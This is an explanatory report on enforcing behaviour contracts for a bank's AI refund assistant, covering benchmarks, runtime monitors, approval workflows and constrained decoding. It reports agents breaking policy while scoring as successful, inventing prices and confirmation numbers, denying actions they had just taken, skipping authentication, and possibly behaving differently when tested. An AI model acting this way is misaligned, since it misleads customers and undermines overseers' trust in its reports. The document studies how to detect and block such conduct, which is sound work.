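Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 recorded sessions from τ²-bench, in which three older models dealt with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The software extracted rules from each agent's prompt and checked the session against them. Among 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet sessions with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. That figure probably overstates the problem, because 449 of the 723 violations recorded broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Violations of this rule also dominated Xiao and colleagues' results.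 OpenAI's o4-mini skipped required authentication seven times before changing an account, which would matter much more to a bank. The other two models never did this, but all three had similar outcome scores, so the scores did not reveal the difference.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a correct result reached through a violation a "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A GPT-5 judge then checked whether each agent had:

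- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- done what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

A success was corrupt if the agent failed any of these checks. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, and up to 78% of Mistral's were. In retail, Mistral completed more tasks than Kimi (68% against 61%), but Kimi was ahead by 27% to 16% once corrupt successes were excluded. No model completed more than 24% of tasks properly on all four attempts. Many of the violations were serious. Mistral, for instance, invented prices and confirmation numbers, which a customer might rely on.

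GPT-5 was both the judge in this study and one of the agents under test, so the judging could have favoured it. The researchers read all 131 airline cases that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but they did not check the remaining successes for violations it had missed. The airline tasks are also unreliable, since 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or specification, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page. The retail results do not depend on those tasks and show a similar range.

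*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers banking and five other regulated fields. In one of its tasks, a customer reports a payment she did not authorise, and the bank requires her to confirm the report in writing. US rules oblige the bank to tell her this and give her the address, but an agent can file the dispute correctly without doing so. Across 840 runs with seven models, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. The grader used rules to check order and permissions and a judge model to check language. A single failed finding failed the whole run, so errors in individual findings accumulate. If the grader made ten findings per run and each was wrong 2% of the time, it would fail 18% of fully compliant runs. The true gap between the two rates may therefore be smaller than the published one, although errors on that scale would not explain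 most of it.

Huyut found a fault that is harder to see, in which the agent breaks a rule but its reply looks correct. Four models handled 3,120 sessions at the simulated bank, and 287 of these contained a violation. In 26% of those 287 sessions, the agent also denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that it could not cancel the loan. Huyut had scripted that request in advance with wording that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of the denials. Even so, a reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Contact centres often check quality by reading or listening to conversations, but reviewers of an assistant that can move money also need to see its tool calls.

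### From tests to live customers

Test designers know the right answer in advance, whereas a bank no longer does after release. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, use this knowledge in a benchmark with 97 banking tasks and 698 policy and product documents. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy and her transaction history require the agent to cancel it. Tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The grader compares the final state of the database with a state calculated beforehand. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the grader needs no judge model for 96 of the 97 tasks.

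When Shi and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and none completed more than 13.4% on four attempts in a row. The best score was still only 39.7% when the researchers put the necessary documents in the prompt, so search was only part of the difficulty. Barres, a co-author of the benchmark, reported in May that the best single-attempt score had risen to 37.4%. In October, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page listed a self-reported 38.1% for a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, so the current record may be higher. All these scores measure only the final state, so they may include corrupt successes.

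In live use, nobody works out the correct final state before a customer writes in. The ledger can show that a refund was larger than the fee, but not that the customer needed a different remedy. The bank therefore depends more on procedural rules and judge models, and has fewer ways to check whether the judge models are right.

Live traffic is also harder than most tests. Huyut's first pilot had a short policy, one message per customer and dates converted into numbers of days. The agents handled 97.3% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on how the software around the model was arranged. Huyut then wrote a longer manual, used calendar dates, combined requests and added a second message from the customer. In the full study, the same models handled 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correctly. A bank that had stopped after the first pilot would have seriously underestimated the assistant's error rate.

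NatWest tried to make its tests realistic by simulating customers from telephone transcripts and case records. On about 3,000 simulated cases, five models classified reports 20% to 31% more accurately than the bank's old telephone menu system. When the bank's own specialists played the customers, the average gain was 16%. The lower figure is safer for planning, though the two tests may not have used the same models or versions of the assistant.

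Simulated customers can also create faults. Cao and colleagues found that theirs sometimes ended a session in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried out the action and occasionally passed the test by accident. A model that detects a test may also follow the rules more closely than it would with a real customer, so the bank should run the same detectors on test and live sessions and compare the results.

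### Finding violations that no clause names

All these detectors look for violations of written clauses. They would miss the case of the customer who got back only one of her three $30 fees when her wages arrived late through the bank's fault, because it passes every check in the contract. The bank has to learn about such cases in other ways, and each one it discovers should lead to a new clause and a new test.

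Complaints are the most obvious source. If this customer writes again to say that she is still $60 short, the complaints team can see that the policy was not meant for her case. The bank could then require the assistant to refer customers to staff whenever a fee may result from the bank's error, and add her conversation to the tests with personal details removed. It should also add a test in which a customer wrongly blames the bank, to check whether the assistant now sends everybody to staff. But complaints are biased, because people rarely complain about a refund they should not have received, and those who don't understand a charge may never question it.

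Reviewing a random sample of conversations can reveal problems that nobody has noticed. The reviewer should answer an open question, such as whether the bank would be content to defend the conversation to the customer, before looking at the list of clauses, because a reviewer who starts from the list tends to find only what is on it. Rare faults require large samples. If an unknown fault affects one conversation in a thousand, a monthly sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including a case, while a 95% chance requires about 3,000 conversations, or 250 hours of reading. The bank can sample more heavily from conversations where a mistake would be serious, such as those with a refund or a distressed customer, as long as it still draws some from all the rest.

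Reversed transactions reveal mistakes that someone has already corrected. Suppose the bank's payment system automatically returns some wrongly charged fees overnight, and the assistant refunds the same fees during the day. Each refund follows the written rule, but staff later take back the second payment. A weekly list of reversed refunds, grouped by the reason staff gave, would reveal the pattern. The bank would then add a clause requiring the assistant to check for a pending automatic refund before it pays, and a test using an account that has one. However, reversals arrive days or weeks late, and they don't reveal harm caused only by what the assistant says.

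Unusual patterns of tool use can appear sooner. The assistant might normally read one account per conversation and then, after a change to its prompt, start reading the accounts of everyone at the same address. If no reply contains another customer's data, the assistant has not broken clause 6, but it is looking at records it does not need. A daily count of account lookups would show the change. The bank could add a clause that limits lookups to accounts belonging to the customer who passed the identity check, and enforce it with a rule. Counts have the base-rate problem too, since most unusual days have an innocent cause, such as a new fee that brings a surge of refund requests. The bank should treat an unusual pattern as a reason to read some traces, not as a violation.

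Once the bank has written the new clause, it can run the detector over the traces it has kept. If the bank finds that the assistant has refunded each of 340 fees twice since March, it knows how long the fault has lasted and which customers it affects. It can do this only if it stored the relevant details at the time and privacy rules allowed it to keep them.

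## Blocking forbidden actions before they take effect

A detector that searches stored traces can find 340 double refunds, but only after the bank has paid them. The third premise in the case for behaviour contracts is that a bank can stop violations before they take effect, without relying on the model to follow instructions. Blocking actions is easier than blocking words, because a refund happens only when other software carries it out.

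### Why the tool call is the place to enforce

The refund assistant can change a customer's account only through a tool call, which is easy to check because it is structured. A program can compare the number in the amount field with a limit, whereas it would have to interpret a sentence such as "I'll sort out those charges for you".

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and puts the program that checks its calls entirely outside it. The program applies the same check regardless of why the model made a call, so it blocks a forbidden refund whether the model misread the policy or hostile text in a message or document misled it.

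Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect and the facts supplied to the check are accurate. Both conditions depend on the bank's own software. If the assistant can also issue goodwill credits through an older tool that nobody connected to the check, a working refund limit will not stop those payments. If the identity tool returns a page headed "Request successful" even when the customer has given the wrong answers, a check that looks for the word "successful" will accept a customer who failed to prove their identity.

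### Limits on one call and rules about a session

The simplest checks are banks' existing access permissions and limits on the amount of a single call, because neither needs any memory of the conversation.

Enforcing rules about order, history and count requires a record of what has already happened. Xiao and colleagues wrote short sequences in which each call is legitimate on its own. In one, an agent pays a refund without an earlier policy check. In another, it edits a customer's file after the anti-money-laundering check on that file. In a third, it makes three transfers when the policy allows two. A program that examines one call at a time can't detect these violations, but the researchers' software, ContrAgent, caught them. They chose the sequences to demonstrate this difference, so the result doesn't show how often such violations occur.

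Clause 2 of the refund assistant's contract governs the order of actions by requiring the assistant to retrieve the current refund rule before any refund. Clause 4 limits the running total of refunds in one conversation to $50.

### How ContrAgent checks a call

ContrAgent first reduces each action to answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. These can cover tool calls, amounts, counts, whether a tool's result contains a given text, and whether the caller holds a permission. ContrAgent uses no language model to answer them, so the same trace always produces the same answers.

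A rule combines these tests using temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about the order of events. ContrAgent uses a version for finite traces, since every conversation ends. It has four main operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X (next) | True at the next action | After a failed identity check, the next action is a transfer to staff |
| F (eventually) | True now or at some later action before the session ends | After a complaint, the assistant opens a case |
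| G (always) | True now and at every later action | Refunds in the session total no more than $50 |
| U (until) | The first condition stays true until the second becomes true, and the second does become true | No refund until the assistant has found the current rule |

In this notation, clause 2 is

(not refund U rule found) or G (not refund)

Here "refund" is true when the proposed action is a refund call, and "rule found" is true when a policy search has returned the rule now in force. The formula means that the assistant makes no refund call until it has found the rule, or makes none at all. The second half of the formula is necessary because U requires its second condition to come true, and a conversation without a refund may not need a policy search. The test for "rule found" should read the search result. If it checked only that a search was made, a search that returned last year's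 policy would count.

ContrAgent compiles each formula into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton for clause 2 has three states. It starts in "rule not found". When a search returns the rule, the automaton moves to "rule found" and stays there for the rest of the session. If the model proposes a refund before the rule is found, the automaton moves permanently to "violated". At runtime, the software computes only the state it needs at each step, so checking the hundredth action takes no longer than checking the first.

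Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and one for its guarantee. Together they produce one of three verdicts. FAIL means that no continuation of the session could satisfy the guarantee, although the assumption may still hold. IDLE means that no continuation could satisfy the assumption, so the guarantee no longer binds the assistant. ACTIVE applies in all other cases, including when the assistant still has to do something.

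If a proposed call would produce FAIL or IDLE, ContrAgent blocks it by default. The bank can instead have it redirect the call to a safer alternative or escalate it to a person. The model receives a message that includes the contract's name, a brief reason for the refusal and, where possible, a step to take first. For example, if the assistant proposes a refund too early, the message can tell it to search the policy and try again. The customer may notice only a short delay.

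### Two refunds of $30

Suppose a customer has paid two overdraft fees of $30 this month and asks for both back. ContrAgent's published list of tests has a running count of calls and a running total of tokens, but no running total of payments. The bank would have to add one, which Xiao and colleagues' definitions allow. The session could then go like this:

| Proposed action | State of clause 2 | Refund total if allowed | Result |
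|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account | Rule not found | $0 | Allowed |
| Search the policy, which returns the current rule | Rule found | $0 | Allowed |
| Refund the first $30 fee | Rule found | $30 | Allowed |
| Refund the second $30 fee | Rule found | $60 | Blocked |

Each refund is below $50, so a limit on single calls would allow both, but the second breaks the limit on the session total. ContrAgent blocks the second refund and removes that call from its record. The total returns to $30, so a later $20 refund would still pass clause 4.

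The counter starts again at zero in every session. If the customer accepted the first refund on Monday and asked for the second on Tuesday, the total on Tuesday would be only $30, and clause 4 would allow the second refund. The bank has to rely on clause 3, which checks eligibility against the ledger. The ledger would show Monday's refund, and the policy covers only one fee in twelve months.

A ledger check can still fail if the customer has two sessions open at once, because both can read the ledger before either refund is paid. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call against stored records, including those of a refund made the day before. But the paper assumes that no other process changes those records in the meantime. A bank with thousands of customers online can't assume this. Its payment software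 has to check the ledger and make the payment in one indivisible step, so that the check on the second request always includes the first refund.

This suggests putting limits on money in the payment software, which handles every session, and rules about the order of actions in a monitor such as ContrAgent, because the payment software has no record of policy searches.

### Actions that the assistant leaves out

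A monitor can block a call, but it cannot force the model to make one, such as the call that opens a complaint case under clause 7. ContrAgent partly addresses this. If a rule requires a certain tool at the next action, the software prompts the model to call it and rejects any other action. If the rule allows the model until the end of the session, the software prompts it then to complete any remaining required actions.

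Both methods still depend on the model's response and on a test that recognises the complaint. For clause 7, that test is a judge model. The bank can avoid depending on the model's response by having ordinary software open the case, as it does for transfers to staff under clause 10.

Refusing tool calls can enforce only clauses 2, 3 and 4 of the ten, because clauses 7 and 10 require an action and the other five limit what the assistant's replies may contain.

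### How well blocking worked in live tests

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a bank had 21 services, such as transferring money, with an average of 2.67 rules each. For example, a transfer could not exceed the available balance. For each service, the researchers varied which rules the customer's situation satisfied, so that some requests were permitted and others forbidden. A program that encoded the same rules determined the right outcome. To pass, an agent had to make the required checks before acting, break no rule and leave the database in the right state.

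Xiao and colleagues compared four arrangements on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, as the agent. "Completed" is the share of permitted requests that the agent carried out, and "blocked" is the share of forbidden requests that did not go through.

| Arrangement | Bank: completed | Bank: blocked | All domains: completed | All domains: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
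| Model alone, without the procedure | 70% | 65% | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 58% | 100% | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 42% | 100% | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 70% | 100% | 90% | 98% |

In the bank domain, all three safeguards stopped every forbidden request, so they differed only in how they affected ordinary customers. With the procedure in its prompt, the model refused some requests that it should have accepted, and a second model acting as a guard refused even more. ContrAgent did not reduce the number of permitted requests completed. It added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task, compared with 0.9 seconds for the longer prompt and 1.3 seconds for the second model.

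ContrAgent's advantage over the prompt grew with the number of rules. For tasks with one or two rules, the prompt did better, completing 87% of permitted requests against ContrAgent's 78%, and both blocked every forbidden request. With three or four rules, ContrAgent completed 77% of permitted requests and the prompt 62%. With ten or more, the prompt completed only 18%, while ContrAgent completed every permitted request and blocked every forbidden one. The model alone blocked 79% of forbidden requests in the simplest tasks and none in the most complex.

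Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether the bank can avoid relying on the model's obedience. When they switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden requests blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. But the share of permitted requests completed with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor cannot make a weak model more capable.

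A model may also respond badly when a call is blocked. In the healthcare domain, ContrAgent reduced the share of completed requests from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after being told that a call was blocked. At a bank, the same failure would leave an eligible customer without her refund.

These results call for some caution. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so they have a commercial interest in ContrAgent's success. They also built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses to score agents, and a bank's policies are rarely as clear as those procedures. The sample is also small. Even if all 40 bank tasks had contained a forbidden request, 40 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

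### Violations that no rule covered

A second test with SOPBench gave a much less favourable result. Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts on recorded sessions from 23 models and found that ContrAgent would have caught 75.1% of the unsafe sessions. To find out whether misread events explained the rest, they gave the software perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded. This raised the figure only to 75.4%. They conclude that the remaining sessions got through because no rule in the contracts covered them.

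ContrAgent caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe recorded sessions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is hard to reconcile with the live test, where it blocked 98% of forbidden requests with the same model. The contracts may have covered the 280 live tasks better than the recorded ones. Until somebody explains the difference, a bank should plan on the lower figure.

False alarms were less of a problem. ContrAgent flagged fewer than 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models, and 4.5% for the worst model. At the refund assistant's volume, a 1% rate would still wrongly interrupt about 2,000 conversations a month.

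The τ²-bench results also depend on which rules the software enforces. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules, leaving out any that needed facts from the company's database. When they excluded the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, the share of tasks in which Claude 3.7 succeeded without a violation on all four attempts rose from zero to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. They scored conversations after they had finished, so the rule didn't interrupt any, but a bank that enforced it live would have interrupted nearly all of Claude's successful ones.

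The third premise therefore holds for a forbidden action if the bank has a rule against it and every route to the action passes through the check. In the recorded sessions, incomplete rules appear to be a larger weakness than routes that bypass the check, which is a problem for the first premise, that a bank can write down in advance the behaviours that matter.

### Other ways to build the check

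*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, take a set action, ask a person, or have the model examine its own plan. Having the model examine its plan relies on the model again, so a bank should not use that response for a hard clause. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, with delays of milliseconds, but they did not test it on bank tasks.

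Agent-C can check a call while the model is still writing it. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares the proposed call with the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model rewrite that part. Checking unfinished calls requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. With a rented model, Agent-C checks the call once it is complete and requests a new one if it breaks a rule, so for most banks it would work much like the other systems.

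One of Kamath and colleagues' tests resembles the refund assistant's work. A customer asked a shop to send her refund to PayPal, although she had paid by another method and the policy allowed refunds only to the original method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment even though its prompt contained the rule. Agent-C compared the request with the recorded payment method and refused. Across the retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share of conversations that followed the policy from 93% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C refuses any call that breaks an encoded rule, so a perfect policy score is expected, and the score would not fall if the rules left out a policy requirement.

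*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, checks the rule itself more thoroughly. A language model writes the policy as program code, and a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets its preconditions and postconditions, much as Hoare intended. However, another language model reads the session and fills in the values the code needs. The proof can show that the code refuses every refund to a customer who has not passed the identity check, but if that model wrongly marks the check as passed, the verified code will approve the refund. A bank should take such values directly from its own records wherever it can.

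Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation. In security tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task at the first violation was completely safe, but the agent finished none of its legitimate tasks. Refusing only the offending tool call let it finish about 45% of them. When the agent was instead told about the violation and asked for a new plan, it finished 62%, but about 12% of the harmful attempts succeeded. Combining the refusal with the explanation and request for a new plan worked best, with about 63% of tasks finished and almost no harmful attempts successful. This supports ContrAgent's practice of refusing the call and explaining why.

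FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues' system, uses Datalog, a rule language from database research. It records which messages and results could have influenced each action, including across several agents. A single line can deny any protected call that has no approval in its history. According to Xiao and colleagues, FORGE's rules can require that something happened earlier but cannot require a later action, so they could express clause 2 but not clause 7.

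Palumbo and colleagues tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) with and without FORGE, keeping the policy in the prompt both times. Most banks would probably combine FORGE with a policy in the prompt, which the SOPBench test did not do. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average share of successful tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The small gain in retail suggests that better models leave less for a monitor to correct. A bank still needs the monitor to catch the occasional call that a good model gets wrong. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

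### Approval by a person

The software can hold calls that are neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden until a person decides. In Wang and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user to confirm. This can prevent a payment to the wrong person, but it would do little to protect a bank from wrong refunds. A customer will readily confirm a refund she is not entitled to, so a member of staff has to approve held refunds instead.

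Kaul and colleagues give each proposed action one of three outcomes: permit, review or deny. If several sets of rules apply, the strictest outcome takes precedence. An approval satisfies the need for a review but does not extend the agent's permissions. A supervisor could therefore approve a doubtful $45 refund, but not a $70 payment that the assistant isn't permitted to make. She would have to make that payment under her own authority.

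The approval must also reach the software by a route that the model cannot use. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents a tool that records the customer's consent before certain changes. Because the model calls this tool, it can record consent that the customer never gave and still satisfy the rule. A button in the bank's app or on the supervisor's screen avoids this. Each approval should apply to one exact tool call, so the model can't change the account or the amount afterwards.

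Approving requests easily becomes routine. Suppose staff must approve every refund, and 200,000 conversations a month lead to 20,000 refund requests, of which 100 should be refused. At five minutes per request, the reviews take about 1,670 hours a month, or eleven full-time reviewers, and a careful reviewer finds a request to refuse about once every two working days. At 20 seconds per request, one person could review them all.

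Reviewers have an incentive to approve refunds quickly. A refusal needs an explanation and keeps a customer waiting, while an approval takes one click and is right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers may never hear about the wrong approvals, and they may also assume that the software has already checked anything important. After a few months, they could be signing off every refund with very little scrutiny.

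The bank can prevent some of this by asking for fewer approvals. If rules settle the ordinary refunds and only 500 doubtful cases a month go to staff, careful review takes about 42 hours a month. If a fifth of those cases should be refused, refusing becomes a normal part of the job. The screen should show the customer's words, the rule and the ledger entry, and the approve button should work only after the reviewer selects the reason the refund is due. The bank can also add a few requests it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers refuse.

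Finally, the bank has to decide what happens when no member of staff answers a request to approve a refund. If the software pays after ten minutes without a reply, refunds go out unchecked whenever staff are busy. If it refuses, eligible customers lose their refunds because the bank is short of staff. For a $30 fee, it is usually better to keep the request open, hold the payment, and have the assistant tell the customer when a member of staff will decide.

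## Constraining what an answer can contain

Software can hold a refund call while it checks the details, but a sentence can do harm as soon as the customer reads it. If the refund assistant tells a customer that her $30 will be back by Friday, she may spend the money before it arrives. To satisfy the third premise for replies, the bank has to control each one before the customer sees it. It can limit what the model can write, or check the draft once the model has finished. Many chat services display each word as the model produces it, so a bank that wants to check the whole draft has to hold the reply back until the check is done.

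### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding changes how the software around a language model picks each token. The bank first writes a schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the values each field may take. For example, a field called "decision" might accept only "approve", "decline" or "refer to staff". A grammar does the same job with more general rules about which strings of text are valid. The software then repeats these steps for each token:

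1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
2. A parser, a program that reads the output so far, lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the output.

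*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described this procedure when OpenAI's customers could not yet use it, because the company did not give them the token probabilities. Several providers now run it on their own servers, so a bank that rents its model can send a schema with the request.

An instruction in the prompt can make a forbidden word less likely, whereas constrained decoding makes it impossible. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that constrained decoding doesn't ensure that the model finishes the output or that the content is right. A reply that reaches its length limit can stop halfway through a record, so the bank's software must reject incomplete records.

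Constraining an answer to a schema adds a delay that depends on the software. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed two common programs. XGrammar needed 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a schema, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. A bank can prepare a fixed schema in advance, but if the schema changes with each customer, it needs a faster program such as XGrammar.

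### When a constraint turns doubt into a decision

Suppose a customer's refund request is unclear, and the model gives "refer to staff" a probability of 0.5, "approve" 0.3 and "decline" 0.2. The person who wrote the schema wanted a definite answer and left out "refer to staff". The software sets that option to zero and divides the other two by 0.5:

approve = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

decline = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

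The model's most probable answer was to ask a person, but the constraint makes it return a decision every time. At a temperature of zero, the assistant always approves a request that it would always have sent to staff without the constraint. The trace contains a valid "approve" and doesn't show that asking a person was more probable.

If a schema requires a fee date and doesn't accept an empty value (null), the model has to supply a date even when the customer never gave one. The bank can prevent this by allowing every field to be marked as missing or uncertain. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from business documents, requires systems to return null for anything the document leaves unanswered.

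Masking one token at a time also distorts the probabilities of answers that are several tokens long, because the parser checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to complete one. Suppose the schema allows only "eligible" and "not eligible". Without this constraint, the model would write "not eligible" with a probability of 0.10, "eligible" with 0.05, and "eligible if a manager agrees" with 0.85. If the software drew whole answers and discarded the invalid ones, it would return "eligible" one time in three (0.05 out of 0.15). With masking, it returns "eligible" nine times in ten, because 90% of the model's answers start with that word and the software blocks the condition only after the model has written it.

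*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one output should have a probability of 1/17 and masking raises it to 1/2. Correcting this exactly requires the total probability of all valid ways to finish the output, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. A refund decision has only a few valid answers, so a bank with access to the token probabilities could score each complete answer and compare them. A bank without that access should at least test how often the schema changes the decision.

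### Valid form and true content

If the overdraft fee is $30 and the model writes 35 in a field that requires a number, the output is valid. A range limit would catch $3,500 but not $35.

Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the five produced valid output in 79% to 93% of tasks, and constrained decoding raised all of them to 100%. It also corrected some content. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, and when forced to write numbers, they wrote the right ones. But on a task that required a web search and then an email, one model made only the search call, with or without the constraint. Another made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The same could happen under clause 7 of the refund contract, which requires the complaints system to confirm a case. A schema can require a description of the complaint, but the model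 can still fill that field with useless text.

Larger models make fewer mistakes in format, so the main problem is mistakes in content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from text into a given schema. Nearly all outputs were valid, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. On meeting transcripts, the best result was 23.7%. Exact matching exaggerates the problem, since "United States" scores zero where the answer key has "American". The researchers also work for a company whose model is in the ranking. Even so, a bank can't assume a fee is correct because the output is valid.

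Models can also fail to produce valid output for financial documents. A separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), includes a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, and no frontier model tested produced a valid output for it. In another of its subject areas, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content check. A refund decision needs only a few fields, which is a good reason to keep its schema short.

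### Filling in facts from the bank's records

The bank can avoid most wrong figures by not letting the model write figures. The model chooses a template and identifies a record, and ordinary software fills in the rest. For the customer with the $30 fee, the template could be:

"The bank charged you an overdraft fee of [amount] on [date]. You can have it back because [rule]."

The model outputs only the name of this template and the fee's reference number. Software reads the amount and date from the ledger and the wording of the rule from the policy library. The output has no field where the model could write an amount such as $35 itself.

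Templates are older than language models. *A practical approach to dialogue response generation in closed domains* (2017) describes a system that suggested templates to customer-service staff, and proposes filling more of the gaps from internal systems as a next step. The usual problem with templates is that they sound repetitive. *Rethinking E-Commerce Search* (2023) suggests having a language model describe a few records in varied ways and turning those descriptions into templates. A bank could do this before release and have staff approve each template.

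Constrained decoding makes the method much stronger, because the software can write a new schema for each step of a conversation. It can allow only the reference numbers of fees on this customer's account. It can also leave out every template that reports a refund until the payment system has confirmed one. Until then, the model can't select "I have refunded your fee", whatever the customer says.

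The model can still choose the wrong record. If the customer has paid two overdraft fees this month, both reference numbers are valid, and the reply may describe the fee she didn't ask about. This error is better than an invented amount because the reply states a real date and charge, so she has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. An outdated ledger or policy library would still produce a wrong reply, as it would with a human clerk.

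A conversation made only of templates would handle unusual questions badly, so most banks will want the model to write some sentences freely. A rule can reject digits in those sentences, but it also has to handle amounts and deadlines written in words, such as "thirty dollars", "half of it" and "by the end of the week". Each sentence the bank moves from free text to a template removes one place where the model can state a fact or make a promise of its own.

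### Does a required format make answers worse?

Constraining the form of an answer might make its content worse. Research from 2024 found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Many researchers blamed token masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested that explanation with six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats.

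| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for a format, and software enforces it | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt included a format instruction, and enforcing the format added little. The team found a similar effect in writing. When models had to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, a judge model rated their prose lower even after the researchers removed the markup.

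Other evidence suggests the effect is small or absent. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which would mean earlier studies partly measured something else. Lee and colleagues themselves found little or no loss in three of the four commercial models they tested when the prompt asked for a format.

But averages can hide a failure in one model. GPT-5.4-nano, one of those three, did well with enforced JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 percentage points when the software enforced XML, another notation. It wrote placeholders instead of answers. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, got 92.5% of first attempts right in plain JSON and 35.0% with enforcement. Averaged over all the models in that study, enforcement changed first-attempt accuracy by only two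 to three points on the three kinds of record with comparable figures, and raised it on one of them.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Format constraints often harm open models on tasks that need reasoning, usually don't harm recent commercial ones, and occasionally make a particular combination of model and format perform very badly. None of these studies involved bank refunds, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of the task, so a bank has to test the combination it will use. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) recommends recording validity, correctness and delay separately, since a high score on one can hide a poor score on another.

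If the test shows a loss, the bank can let the model answer freely first and then have it put the answer into the schema. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The extra step roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a second wait. For the refund assistant, the free draft would also show whether the model's original answer was to refer the case to staff.

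### Checking the finished reply

Free text needs a check before the customer sees it. Suppose a model takes three seconds to write a reply and a judge model takes two seconds to check it. The customer waits five seconds for the first word, which she would otherwise see almost at once. If the judge model rejects the draft and the first model writes another, she waits ten seconds.

Rules are the fastest way to check a reply. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes three that suit bank replies. They test whether the output has the right structure, whether each value appears in the source document, and whether the figures add up. The second test can miss a wrong fee. If the bank charges $30 for an overdraft and $35 for a returned payment, a reply that quotes $35 for the overdraft passes because $35 is in the fee schedule. To catch this error, the rule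 has to compare the amount with the entry for that fee.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, check structured details (dates, numbers and identifiers) for an exact match with the source, and free text for similar meaning. Their software treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but rejects a wrong serial number. In reports on damaged medical devices, it found over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements in free text.

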